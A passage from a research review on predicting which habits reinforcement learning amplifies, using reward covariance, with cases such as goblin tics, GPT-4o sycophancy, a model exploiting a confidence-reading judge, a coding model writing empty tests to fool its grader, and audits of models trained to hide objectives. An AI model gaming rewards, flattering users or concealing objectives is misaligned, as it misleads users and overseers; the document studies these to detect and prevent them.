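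The researchers then removed such properties from responses and rescored the responses. When both the policy and the proxy were Qwen models, formatting accounted for 35% of the rent that training had added. With the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4% and resource lists for about 5%. Length and the properties that the researchers could detect by rule together accounted for at most about half of the added rent.

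### Changing what the reward model favours

For the forecasting study, Wang and colleagues selected four properties that a simple program can find and delete: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of external resources. All four resemble categories from the October study. They also tracked length, although shortening a response always removes something else too.

They changed the score effects of these properties by retraining the proxy, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. To its original 3,000 training pairs they added about 2,400 pairs consisting of a response and a copy with one property deleted. For each of these pairs, the training label was a probability:

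label = σ(Δ + δ)

Δ is the gap between the original proxy's scores for the two versions, and δ is the intended change in the score effect. Suppose the proxy scores a response one point higher with headers than without. With δ = 0, the label is σ(1), or 73%, so the retrained model should keep the same gap. The label rises to 99% with δ = 4 and falls to 5% with δ = −4.

Retraining can change a reward model in unintended ways, so the researchers also trained a placebo on the same pairs with δ = 0 throughout. They compared it with eight edited reward models. Each edited model raised or lowered the score effects of headers and of lists, and used one of two settings for summaries and for resource lists. These four properties allow 16 combinations, and the researchers chose eight that let them estimate each property's influence separately.

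The edits were weaker than intended. A δ of 4 corresponds to 1.85 standard deviations, but the score effect of headers moved by only 0.61 to 0.83 on responses from before reinforcement learning. On responses from the policies used in the experiment, the score effect of lists moved by 0.20 to 0.49. The forecasts use the measured changes, so the weaker edits make the test smaller in scale but don't bias it.

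The experiment started from six policies that had trained for 600 steps against the original proxy. Each policy trained for 50 more steps against the placebo, then continued for 200 steps in nine separate runs (54 in total), one against the placebo and one against each edited model. Wang and colleagues always compared an edited run with the placebo run from the same policy, so their forecasts cover only the effect of an edit, not changes that training would have caused anyway.

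### Two ways to forecast

Before the runs, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy and scored them with all nine reward models. From these they computed two forecasts for each property. The covariance forecast is

change in property f ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr)

where Δr is a response's new score minus its old score, and the covariance is within prompts. The constant κ depends on how far training moves the policy.

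The other forecast uses only the changes in score effects, which Wang and colleagues call prices:

change in property f ≈ κ · [Cov(f, f₁) · Δp₁ + Cov(f, f₂) · Δp₂ + …]

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the properties on the researchers' list, and Δp is the change in how much one more unit of a property, such as one more header, affects the score. The two forecasts agree if the edit changes scores only through the listed properties and their effects add up. The covariance forecast doesn't need either assumption, because Δr includes everything the edit changed.

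The researchers fixed both forecasts and the analysis plan in advance, but they fitted the overall scale, κ, to the results, using one value per property. The predicted directions therefore didn't depend on the results. The shares of change explained show only whether a forecast gets the relative sizes right across edits and policies.

### Formatting and length

Two of the eight edits, both favouring summaries and penalizing headers, made responses so long that 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit. Wang and colleagues left both edits out of the main analysis under a rule set in advance. Pairing the other six edits with the four deletable properties gives 24 possible changes. The covariance forecast had the same sign for all six starting policies in 20 of these, and all 20 went in the predicted direction by the end of training.

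The score-effect forecast also got all 20 directions right, but the covariance forecast predicted the sizes of the changes better. This table shows the share of the change that each forecast explained.

| Property | Covariance forecast | Score-effect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

For headers, the score-effect forecast was more accurate. The covariance forecast was off mainly for the two edits that lowered the score of headers, where headers declined two to three times as much as predicted.

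Which forecast explains more depends on which edits are included and whether the properties share a single κ. With all eight edits, the covariance forecast explains 83% and the score-effect forecast 15%. If the analysis drops length and uses a single κ for the four deletable properties, the score-effect forecast explains 69% and the covariance forecast 38%. Wang and colleagues had not planned this second analysis. They attribute its result to resource lists, which appeared in only 3% of responses and changed much less than their covariance implied. With a separate κ for each property, the two forecasts explain similar shares. Score effects may be enough for a developer who cares only about formatting.

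### Why score effects missed length

An edit meant to reward headers can also change the scores of long responses. In an invented example, headers and length each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.2 within prompts. An edit adds 0.5 points per unit of headers and, by accident, 0.3 points per unit of length. The covariance between length and the change in score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.4. The score-effect forecast includes only the intended change, so it predicts 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, a quarter of the true incentive for length.

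There is evidence that this happened. The researchers measured how much the score fell when they deleted a random sentence. Some edits had changed the size of this drop by up to 0.45 standard deviations, even though the training data included pairs intended to keep it constant. Adding this measurement to the score-effect forecast raised the share it explained from 50% to 73%. The covariance forecast stayed at 82%, which makes sense if it already included the change.

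The shorter list can be badly misleading. After the two edits that lowered the score of headers, responses became longer, by 1.28 and 1.54 standard deviations. The score-effect forecast was that they would become shorter, because responses with fewer headers tend to be shorter.

Score effects are also not additive. Wang and colleagues deleted headers, lists or both from 18,537 responses and measured the average drop in standardized score.

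| Deleted | Drop in proxy score | Drop in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 0.174 | 0.313 |
| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 |

Deleting headers and deleting lists separately lowers the proxy score by a total of 0.202, but deleting both together lowers it by 0.485, or 2.4 times as much. The researchers' explanation is that headers and lists can substitute for each other. A response without its headers keeps most of its score as long as it still has lists. Testing one property at a time therefore underestimates how much formatting as a whole raises the score. The exact ratio is uncertain because the program that deleted both also merged each list's lines into a paragraph, which it didn't do when deleting only one.

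By contrast, removing only the headers lowers the gold score more than removing all the formatting does. Removing the headers alone therefore raises a response's rent by 0.14 standard deviations.

Wang and colleagues treat the lack of additivity as separate from the length problem. A more complete list of properties could fix the length forecast, but a forecast with one number per property can't represent two properties that substitute for each other.

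### Upgrades and other training settings

Developers more often replace a reward model with a better one than retrain it to penalize headers. To test this case, the researchers took three of their starting policies and switched to a reward model trained on more data: a Qwen model with 20,000 pairs, a Qwen model with 80,000 pairs, or a Llama model with 20,000 pairs. This time they reused the κ values from the earlier runs, so they predicted the sizes of the changes in advance as well as the directions.

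The covariance forecast explained 66% of the change and correctly predicted all seven directions of change on which the starting policies agreed. When the researchers fitted κ to the new runs, the covariance forecast explained 77% and the score-effect forecast explained 30%. All three upgrades led to longer responses with more formatting, as predicted, so a more accurate reward model does not necessarily reduce length or formatting. The worst error was under the Llama model, where headers increased about three and a half times as much as predicted, though the predicted increase was small.

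The main runs used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. A repeat used GRPO, which divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, so the forecast has to include the same division. In that repeat, the covariance forecast predicted all 22 directions correctly and explained 75% of the change, compared with 55% for score effects.

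Forecasts from the theory of the best policy under a KL penalty were less accurate. According to the theory, dividing the KL weight β by four should eventually quadruple the effect of a change in the reward model. Wang and colleagues raised the scores of headers and lists and trained policies for 400 steps with three values of β.

| KL weight β | Extra formatting elements per response, long run | Extra elements per step, early |
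|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.137 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 0.122 |
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 0.150 |

The long-run effect grew by a factor of only 1.9. The researchers suggest that training has an additional pull towards the starting policy, equivalent to raising β by about 0.0065. In a later test, the equivalent increase in β was 0.0029 after the score of formatting was raised, but no such pull appeared after it was lowered. The early speed hardly depended on β, so over a few hundred steps the number of steps and the learning rate affect κ more than 1/β does.

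### Forecasting whether quality suffers

A forecast for headers doesn't tell a developer whether an edit makes responses worse. But the covariance formula works for any quantity that someone can measure on a response, including rent:

change in rent ≈ κ · Cov(rent, Δr)

This method requires a gold score but no list of properties. Wang and colleagues used it to rank the six edits by how much they would change the rent. Between steps 20 and 30 of training, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.94, where 1 means identical. With six edits, this means the rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent edits. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the actual ranking was nearly the reverse of the predicted one.

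The forecasts succeeded early in training, when the changes in rent were very small, between −0.03 and +0.02 standard deviations. By the end, the changes ranged from almost zero to +0.23. The edit that lowered the score of headers and raised that of lists reduced rent most in the early steps but increased it most by the end. A short trial run would have been just as misleading as the forecast, since the actual rankings at steps 25 and 200 also had a correlation of −0.77. The reversal also appeared when the researchers equalized the spread of scores across reward models, and when they used GRPO.

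The researchers don't have a full explanation. The edits with the largest late increases in rent were mostly those that had moved the policy furthest from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Policies moved especially far when the score for headers fell. The researchers then designed a new test with an increase and a decrease of equal size. The policy again moved further after the decrease, but the gold score did not fall correspondingly.

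The five properties the researchers measured, including length, do not explain the rise in rent. The researchers estimated how much rent was associated with each property, then used the observed changes in those properties to calculate the expected change in rent. They calculated a fall of 0.011 standard deviations, but rent rose by 0.118 on average.

The incentives can change during training. When the covariance was measured again after 400 steps against a reward model edited to score headers and lists lower, the incentive to remove formatting was about twice its original size at β = 0.02. At β = 0.005 it had changed sign, so the same edit now favoured formatting. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation during training.

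The three upgrades did not show a reversal. All of them reduced rent, and they ranked in the predicted order at step 200, with the largest reduction under the Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs. This is encouraging, but three items are easier to order correctly than six. None of the upgrades lowered the score of headers, so they didn't test the kind of change that had caused the most trouble. The same formula also ranked 13 changes from the October study almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97 at step 100), but the researchers already knew those outcomes when they designed the calculation.

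### The behaviour equation in the Beam report

The AI company Reflection used a similar forecast for a much larger model, an open-weight one with 501 billion parameters, and describes it in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Its researchers wanted to predict which behaviours would grow during reinforcement learning, using only the model from just before that training.

They start from GRPO's *advantage*, which is a response's score minus the average for its prompt, divided by the standard deviation. In each batch of training, a behaviour's log-weight grows by

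κη · p · A

where p is the share of responses with the behaviour, A is their average advantage, and κη is a constant for the training set-up. Suppose responses with the behaviour score g standard deviations higher than the others. Their average advantage is then g(1 − p), and that of the others is −gp. The first group's log-weight rises by κη · g · p(1 − p) and the second group's falls by the same amount, so the log-odds of the behaviour change by

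2κη · g · p(1 − p)

With p = 20% and g = 0.5, the average advantages are 0.4 and −0.1, and the log-odds rise by 0.16κη per batch. With p = 1%, the log-odds rise by only about 0.01κη per batch.

Reflection measures p and g before training, from a few dozen groups of scored responses. It fits κη on one completed run and reuses that value for the others.

The Beam equation predicts slower change in rare behaviours than Wang and colleagues' formula, which makes the change in *prevalence* proportional to p(1 − p) for a given score gap. The Beam equation makes the change in log-odds proportional to p(1 − p), so the change in prevalence is proportional to the square of p(1 − p). If two behaviours have the same score advantage, one at 1% gains prevalence about 16 times more slowly than one at 20% under Wang and colleagues' formula, and about 260 times more slowly under the Beam equation. In Wang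 and colleagues' runs, the rare resource lists changed less than a tenth as much, relative to their covariance, as headers, lists and length did. This fits the Beam equation better, but resource lists are only one property.

The report's largest test covers 318 training runs, but it tests a related equation, in which reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards among responses to the same prompt. The predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual ones. Predictions based on the model's best score over several attempts had a correlation of 0.46. The result supports the idea that training can only use differences between responses the model already writes, but it is not evidence about particular behaviours.

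The researchers compared their forecasts with the rates at which automatic graders detected certain misbehaviours in actual training runs. They report that the equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions, but they don't give an overall accuracy. They also used the forecasts to choose filters and reward changes that would reduce rigid templates and unnecessary Markdown.

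Because p and g come from responses sampled before training, the method can't predict tricks that the policy learns later. Beam, for example, learned to exploit a judge that inferred confidence from wording.

Other experiments suggest that prevalence matters. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges with planted biases. In two settings, the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, never exploited the bias. The researchers suspect that the favoured behaviour was too rare for the policy to discover in the available training time.

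*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) covers 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as gibberish or an opening phrase with nothing after it. Before training, the researchers measure how often a language-model judge accepts each kind as correct on 471 problems and how often the policy writes it. They control how often the policy writes each kind by planting it in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples used to prepare the policy. They test the exact answers they planted, because a judge's acceptance rate for one answer can differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points. A forecast based on that average could therefore be far off if the policy always uses the same phrase.

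A large score effect may also have little influence on the policy. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a reward model learned to favour certain responses when a document contained a trigger. The preference measured 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but the corresponding measures for the trained policy were only 0.08 and 0.12. The paper calls reinforcement learning a "lossy transmission channel". According to the covariance formula, however, the rate of loss should vary with how common the responses were and how long training lasted.

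The constant κ may not carry over to a different training set-up either. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted one curve to 13 training recipes in their puzzle experiments. The curve correctly predicted the results of a left-out recipe when its settings lay between those of the others, but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes.

### Trait hitchhiking and the Price equation

Evolutionary biologists use the same covariance to describe natural selection. The Price equation, named after George Price, gives the change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues apply it to a single training step:

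change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Here s is the amount of the trait in a response, and ω is the response's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The second term covers changes in how the same response scores on the trait. It is zero when the trait is a property of the text, since a flattering sentence stays flattering when the model changes.

Suppose a training step raises the share of flattering responses from 20% to 30%. Then ω is 1.5 for flattering responses and 0.875 for the others, and the covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, which equals the observed increase. But calculating ω requires the probabilities from the updated policy, so, as Soubki and colleagues say, the equation can explain a change only after it has happened. Wang and colleagues turn their formula into a forecast by assuming that ω rises in proportion to the score.

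The first experiment with a language model shows how an unrewarded trait can spread. A small Qwen model learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right, then measured how much the model's answers changed when the hints were wrong.

| Share of correct hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
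|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 each |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that can't yet do the arithmetic gains from copying hints only if they are right more often than that. The sums of the Price equation's step-by-step estimates came within 0.016 of the measured change, averaged over the three runs in each condition. However, runs that started from the same model and had equally reliable hints could still end very differently. A forecast from the starting covariance would have been nearly the same for all of them.

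In the second experiment, the traits were features from an existing sparse autoencoder for layer 12 of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after layer 12, using maths word problems, so the features' activations on any given text stayed the same and the second term of the equation was again zero. Before training, they picked 15 of the 32,768 features: the five with the most positive correlation with the reward, the five with the most negative, and five with almost none.

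Across 20 training steps, the Price estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes in the features, and a slope of 1.02. This checks the accounting, which should hold exactly apart from sampling error. The direction in which each feature changed is more interesting, because the researchers had measured the features' correlations with reward in advance. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active and those with a negative one less active, while the five others stayed close to their starting levels overall. Most of the change happened in the first three to five steps, although the model kept improving at maths after that.

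Nobody named these features, so the result doesn't show which behaviours changed. A program, not a reward model, checked the answers, so the features couldn't show a reward model's preferences.

### Forecasts from features found without labels

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, come closest to combining a forecast with the discovery of categories without labels. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on example conversations, trained an SAE on its layer 24 activations, and grouped features that tend to be active together. They then measured how much more active each group was in chosen than in rejected responses in Dolci, an open preference dataset. They predicted that groups with a positive difference would become more active after training on Dolci with DPO, which needs no reward model.

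These predictions explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second set of predictions, for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Some of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

The method also found problems the researchers had not specified in advance. One was that Dolci contains many pairs in which the chosen response complies with a harmful request. After DPO, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters did refuse fewer harmful requests. Other problems were behaviors specific to certain prompts, such as agreeing with users' speculative physics theories and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. Both became more common after training. Nearly all the links the researchers inspected were made up.

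An R² of 0.9 is high, but forecasting the effect of DPO is easier than forecasting the effect of a reward model. DPO trains the policy on the same pairs used to make the forecast, and the researchers measured the changes on prompts from the same dataset. A policy trained with a reward model would respond to what that model had learned from the pairs and to any preferences it had inherited from its original language model.

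The forecast may also be right about a change but wrong about its cause. When the researchers removed examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data, training still made such fan fiction somewhat more common. They think related examples, some from an earlier stage of training, had the same effect. They tried to prevent four of the behaviours tied to particular prompts, but only made-up links fell by a statistically significant amount.

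The table shows where each study's properties came from and whether the researchers made a forecast before training.

| Study | How the researchers got the properties | Source of the properties | Forecast before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, October | Discovered by clustering descriptions | Text of responses that the proxy and gold models scored differently | No |
| Wang and colleagues, November | Chosen by hand | Text of the policy's responses | Yes |
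| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Chosen by hand | Graders' checks of the policy's responses | Yes |
| Soubki and colleagues, hints | Chosen by hand | The policy's answers | No |
| Soubki and colleagues, SAE features | Discovered, then selected by correlation with reward | The policy's activations | Direction only |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Discovered | The policy's activations on preference data | Yes |

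None of these studies discovered properties in a reward model's activations, and no published study appears to have done so and then forecast how common those properties would be in a trained policy. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* found features inside reward models and proposes tracking them during policy training as future work.

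## What known cases of reward hacking show

Several developers have described training runs that made an unwanted habit common. For each run, we can ask in hindsight whether searching the reward signal before training would have found the habit, and which method would have worked.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff began to check the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem very alarming at the time.

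The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Choosing a personality added a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful mentor. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

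That alone doesn't show that the reward was the cause, since a prompt that asks for playful language might produce goblins anyway. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

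Comparing scores on the same task was the decisive part of this check, because creature words probably appear more often in light-hearted tasks, where scores could be higher for other reasons. The comparison also gives the sign of the within-prompt covariance, which determines whether a word becomes more common under weak optimization.

OpenAI's comparison doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. Outputs with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the output again could help separate these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test, or the same comparison for other playful words. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting whether a word will spread, because a word can spread by accompanying something else that raises the score. It does matter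 for fixing the problem, because if the reward favours playful imagery in general, penalizing goblins may only lead the model to use some other creature. OpenAI did find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

A search before training could probably have found this preference, but only if the researcher had used responses written with the Nerdy prompt, because the reward applied only there, and looked for categories as narrow as a single word. Clusters of whole responses might have shown only a playful style. WIMHF, with its 32 features, missed links in a dataset where they were rare, and could have missed goblins for the same reason. A sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features would have had a better chance. So would a simple program that tests every word for an association with the score within each task, although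 it would also return many harmless words.

### Habits that spread beyond their reward

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. OpenAI found that mentions had increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

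The reward model alone could not have revealed that goblins would also appear in responses written without the Nerdy prompt, because the Nerdy reward did not score those responses and so there was no score gap to find. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop, since responses that the model wrote during reinforcement learning later served as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the goblins.

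Whether such a habit spreads seems to depend on the policy and what it has learned before. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on responses that mention goblins, using one system prompt at a time, then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under other prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its responses under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. After training with a prompt for a playful mentor, the habit spread much less, and the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

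The researchers repeated this with sycophancy, short reasoning and reward hacking, and with 15 system prompts. A habit generally spread less when the training prompt moved the model's activations further from those under its default prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Activations measured before fine-tuning can therefore help predict how far a habit will spread, but these activations come from the policy, not the reward model.

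If a model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, training it to do so under a particular prompt no longer confined the habit to that prompt. The average difference between that prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. This resembles OpenAI's feedback loop, in which goblins had entered the general fine-tuning data, although Zhao and colleagues trained their models by imitation, without a reward.

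Another experiment used reinforcement learning on coding problems, with a grader that a model could fool by writing its own empty test. A Qwen model trained under a "programmer" prompt cheated on 49.8% of problems with that prompt, and on 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating. Penalizing changes to the model's responses under its default prompt reduced cheating to at most 0.2%. Accuracy under the training prompt was then 44.2%, slightly below the 45.4% reached without the penalty. The ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy rose only from 38.0% to 40.7%.

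A reward that works as intended can also teach a habit that spreads to other settings. Part of Beam's training used tasks in which a simulated customer left out necessary information, so the model had to ask for it. Afterwards, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The questions were useful in the customer-service tasks, and a search for hidden response categories in those tasks would have found a score gap that nobody would want to remove.

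Reflection responded by adding two graders to its reward for helpful conversation. One penalized unneeded content, such as follow-up questions and praise for the model's own answer. The other penalized withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification instead. The company based each penalty's weight on how often the grader's complaints matched human labels, and the unneeded questions became less common. The report describes these graders as a defence against gaming, so the conversation reward may also have favoured the questions, or at least tolerated them. If so, searching that reward might have revealed part of the problem.

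### When several rewards are combined

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the increase in sycophancy to several modifications that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

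The covariance formula shows how this could happen without a change in either reward. If the combined score is a weighted sum of two rewards, r = a·r₁ + b·r₂, then

Cov(g, r) = a · Cov(g, r₁) + b · Cov(g, r₂)

In a hypothetical example, agreement has a covariance of −0.05 with the primary reward and +0.08 with the user ratings. If the two are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, agreement's covariance with the combined reward is −0.024, and weak optimization makes agreement less common. If they are weighted 0.5 each, the covariance is +0.015, and weak optimization makes agreement more common. A developer who examines only the primary reward model would miss this, no matter how good their method is.

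OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so nobody needed an unlabelled search to discover the category. It would have been easy to measure by comparing the combined scores of responses that agree with the user and responses that don't, which is the same comparison that the theory of sycophancy amplification requires. But OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. This case is therefore better evidence about measuring a known category than about finding hidden ones.

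OpenAI's existing checks were misleading. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But such user trials are judged partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward was based on. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well on them, whether or not it has improved. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

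### A judge that listened for confidence

Reflection wanted Beam to answer factual questions when it knew the answer and to decline otherwise. The original reward had five levels, from best to worst: a confident correct answer, a hedged correct answer, declining, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. A language model judge inferred confidence from the response's wording, and the policy learned to exploit this.

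This case would have been the easiest of these to anticipate. The reward scheme gives a wrong answer more credit if the judge labels it as hedged, so it was clear without looking inside the judge that wording affects the score. A researcher could have measured the effect by adding hedges to fixed answers or removing them, as Fein and colleagues did with reward models. Predicting which wording the policy would settle on is harder. The *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't name that wording, but Reflection's revised judge penalizes empty answers and answers that list several possibilities.

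The revised reward has only three levels: 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, which is more than declining earns only when p is above 50%. The judge now treats many hedged answers as declining, so the policy can gain less by changing its wording.

The same project shows that prevalence also matters for a behaviour developers want. The model rarely declined to answer at first, so before reinforcement learning Reflection fine-tuned it on a small set of examples. In about two thirds of them, the response declined to answer. Reflection then selected questions for which 16 sampled responses earned different rewards.

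### Habits too rare to see at the start

Unwanted habits can also start out very rare. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. Over 200 steps, the reward model's score kept rising, but the policy's score on a separate test of mental health conversations rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Meanwhile, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

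The researchers also trained a policy to write stories, using a public reward model to score them. By the end of training, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. As with the goblins, a habit also appeared in text that the reward didn't cover. The reward model scores only the finished story, but the share of the policy's private reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

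A covariance forecast would probably have missed "Okay", because a sample from the starting policy would have contained few or no replies with that word. Adding it to existing replies and rescoring them would have been a simple test of whether the word itself raises the score, but someone would first have had to think of the word. Features from the reward model's activations might help by suggesting words to test that the policy doesn't use yet. Baldo and colleagues suggest searching a model's internal representations for signs of hacking before they appear in its text, though they didn't look at activations themselves.

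Even a researcher who had found the preference might have ignored it, because beginning one reply with "Okay" is harmless and becomes a problem only when most replies do it. Reflection observed something related in Beam's training, during which it collected new human ratings every two weeks. Early on, people's preferences depended most on how well a response covered the request. As the model improved, coverage mattered less to them and focus mattered more. A reward model that favours thorough answers may therefore match people's preferences at the start and reward excess later. Reflection also reports that an early version of the training collapsed because the policy exploited its reward model, but does not say which property the policy exploited.

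Baldo and colleagues search during training instead. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their scores, looks for suspicious habits among those that scored above the average for their prompt, and may write one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response for the listed habits, and each one found subtracts half a point from the score. The counsellor's final test score was 3.80 with these penalties and 3.37 without them. But the method can't act until a habit has appeared, so replies with "Okay" multiplied just as before until the language model wrote a penalty for them.

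The researchers then used the list of habits to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000. In each new pair, the rejected reply showed at least one listed habit and the preferred reply showed none. The new reward model was about as accurate on test pairs as the old one (78.6% compared with 78.5%). A new policy trained against it also improved at first and then got worse, this time mostly through different habits. A list of preferences may therefore be out of date as soon as a developer uses it to retrain the reward model, in which case the developer has to search again.

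### Searching the trained policy

Another option is to look for hacking in the policy after training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases of reward models and not to reveal that it did so. Four teams that didn't know about this objective then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. They could use behavioural tests and interpretability tools, and some could also search the training data. Three teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without this access failed.

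In the goblin case, a search of the fine-tuning data also revealed tics that nobody had been looking for. However, the audit is only indirect evidence about searching a reward model, because the teams examined the policy. The people who trained the policy had also started from a list of biases, so the audit doesn't test whether anyone could have discovered those biases without labels.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared such tools on a larger scale, using 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders provided little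 benefit for any type of model. The researchers planted these behaviours by fine-tuning, without a reward model, so features in a reward model's activations could still be more useful than these results suggest.

Replaying real conversations is a more direct method. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had a new model write a replacement. They concluded that this would have revealed a form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Their estimates of how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst were off by a factor of roughly ten.

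This method can't detect behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and its results come too late to guide the choice of a reward. But it can be used without knowing which reward caused a habit, so it could also detect a habit that had spread from another prompt or task.

### What a search would have needed

The table sorts the main cases by what someone would have needed to predict them before training.

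| Case | What the prediction required | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Beam's judge | A score gap, visible in the reward scheme itself | Reword fixed answers and score them again |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | The score gap under the combined reward | Compare agreeing and disagreeing responses before and after the weights change |
| Goblins with the Nerdy prompt | The right prompts, and a very narrow category | Compare scores on the same task |
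| "Okay" and "galactic" | Enough prevalence in the policy's responses | Add the word to responses, or read new samples during training |
| Goblins without the Nerdy prompt | Knowledge of how habits spread between prompts | Count the word under other prompts during training |
| Beam's follow-up questions | Knowledge of how habits spread between tasks | Count such questions in ordinary conversations during training |

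These cases can't show how often a method would raise false alarms, because each is known only because somebody noticed a problem. The same reward signals may have favoured hundreds of other words and habits that never became common. A method that flagged all of those along with the goblins would have been useless for predicting which ones would become common.

Planted biases give a rough idea of which biases have an effect, because researchers also know about the ones that had none. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added a bonus to a judge's score for one of four properties, in separate training runs on medical questions and on instructions. The bonus was the same size for each property. The paper also measured how each property was related to good answers in the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means that the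 property was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Task | Favoured property | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical questions | Fixed format | Not reported | Never |
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
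| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
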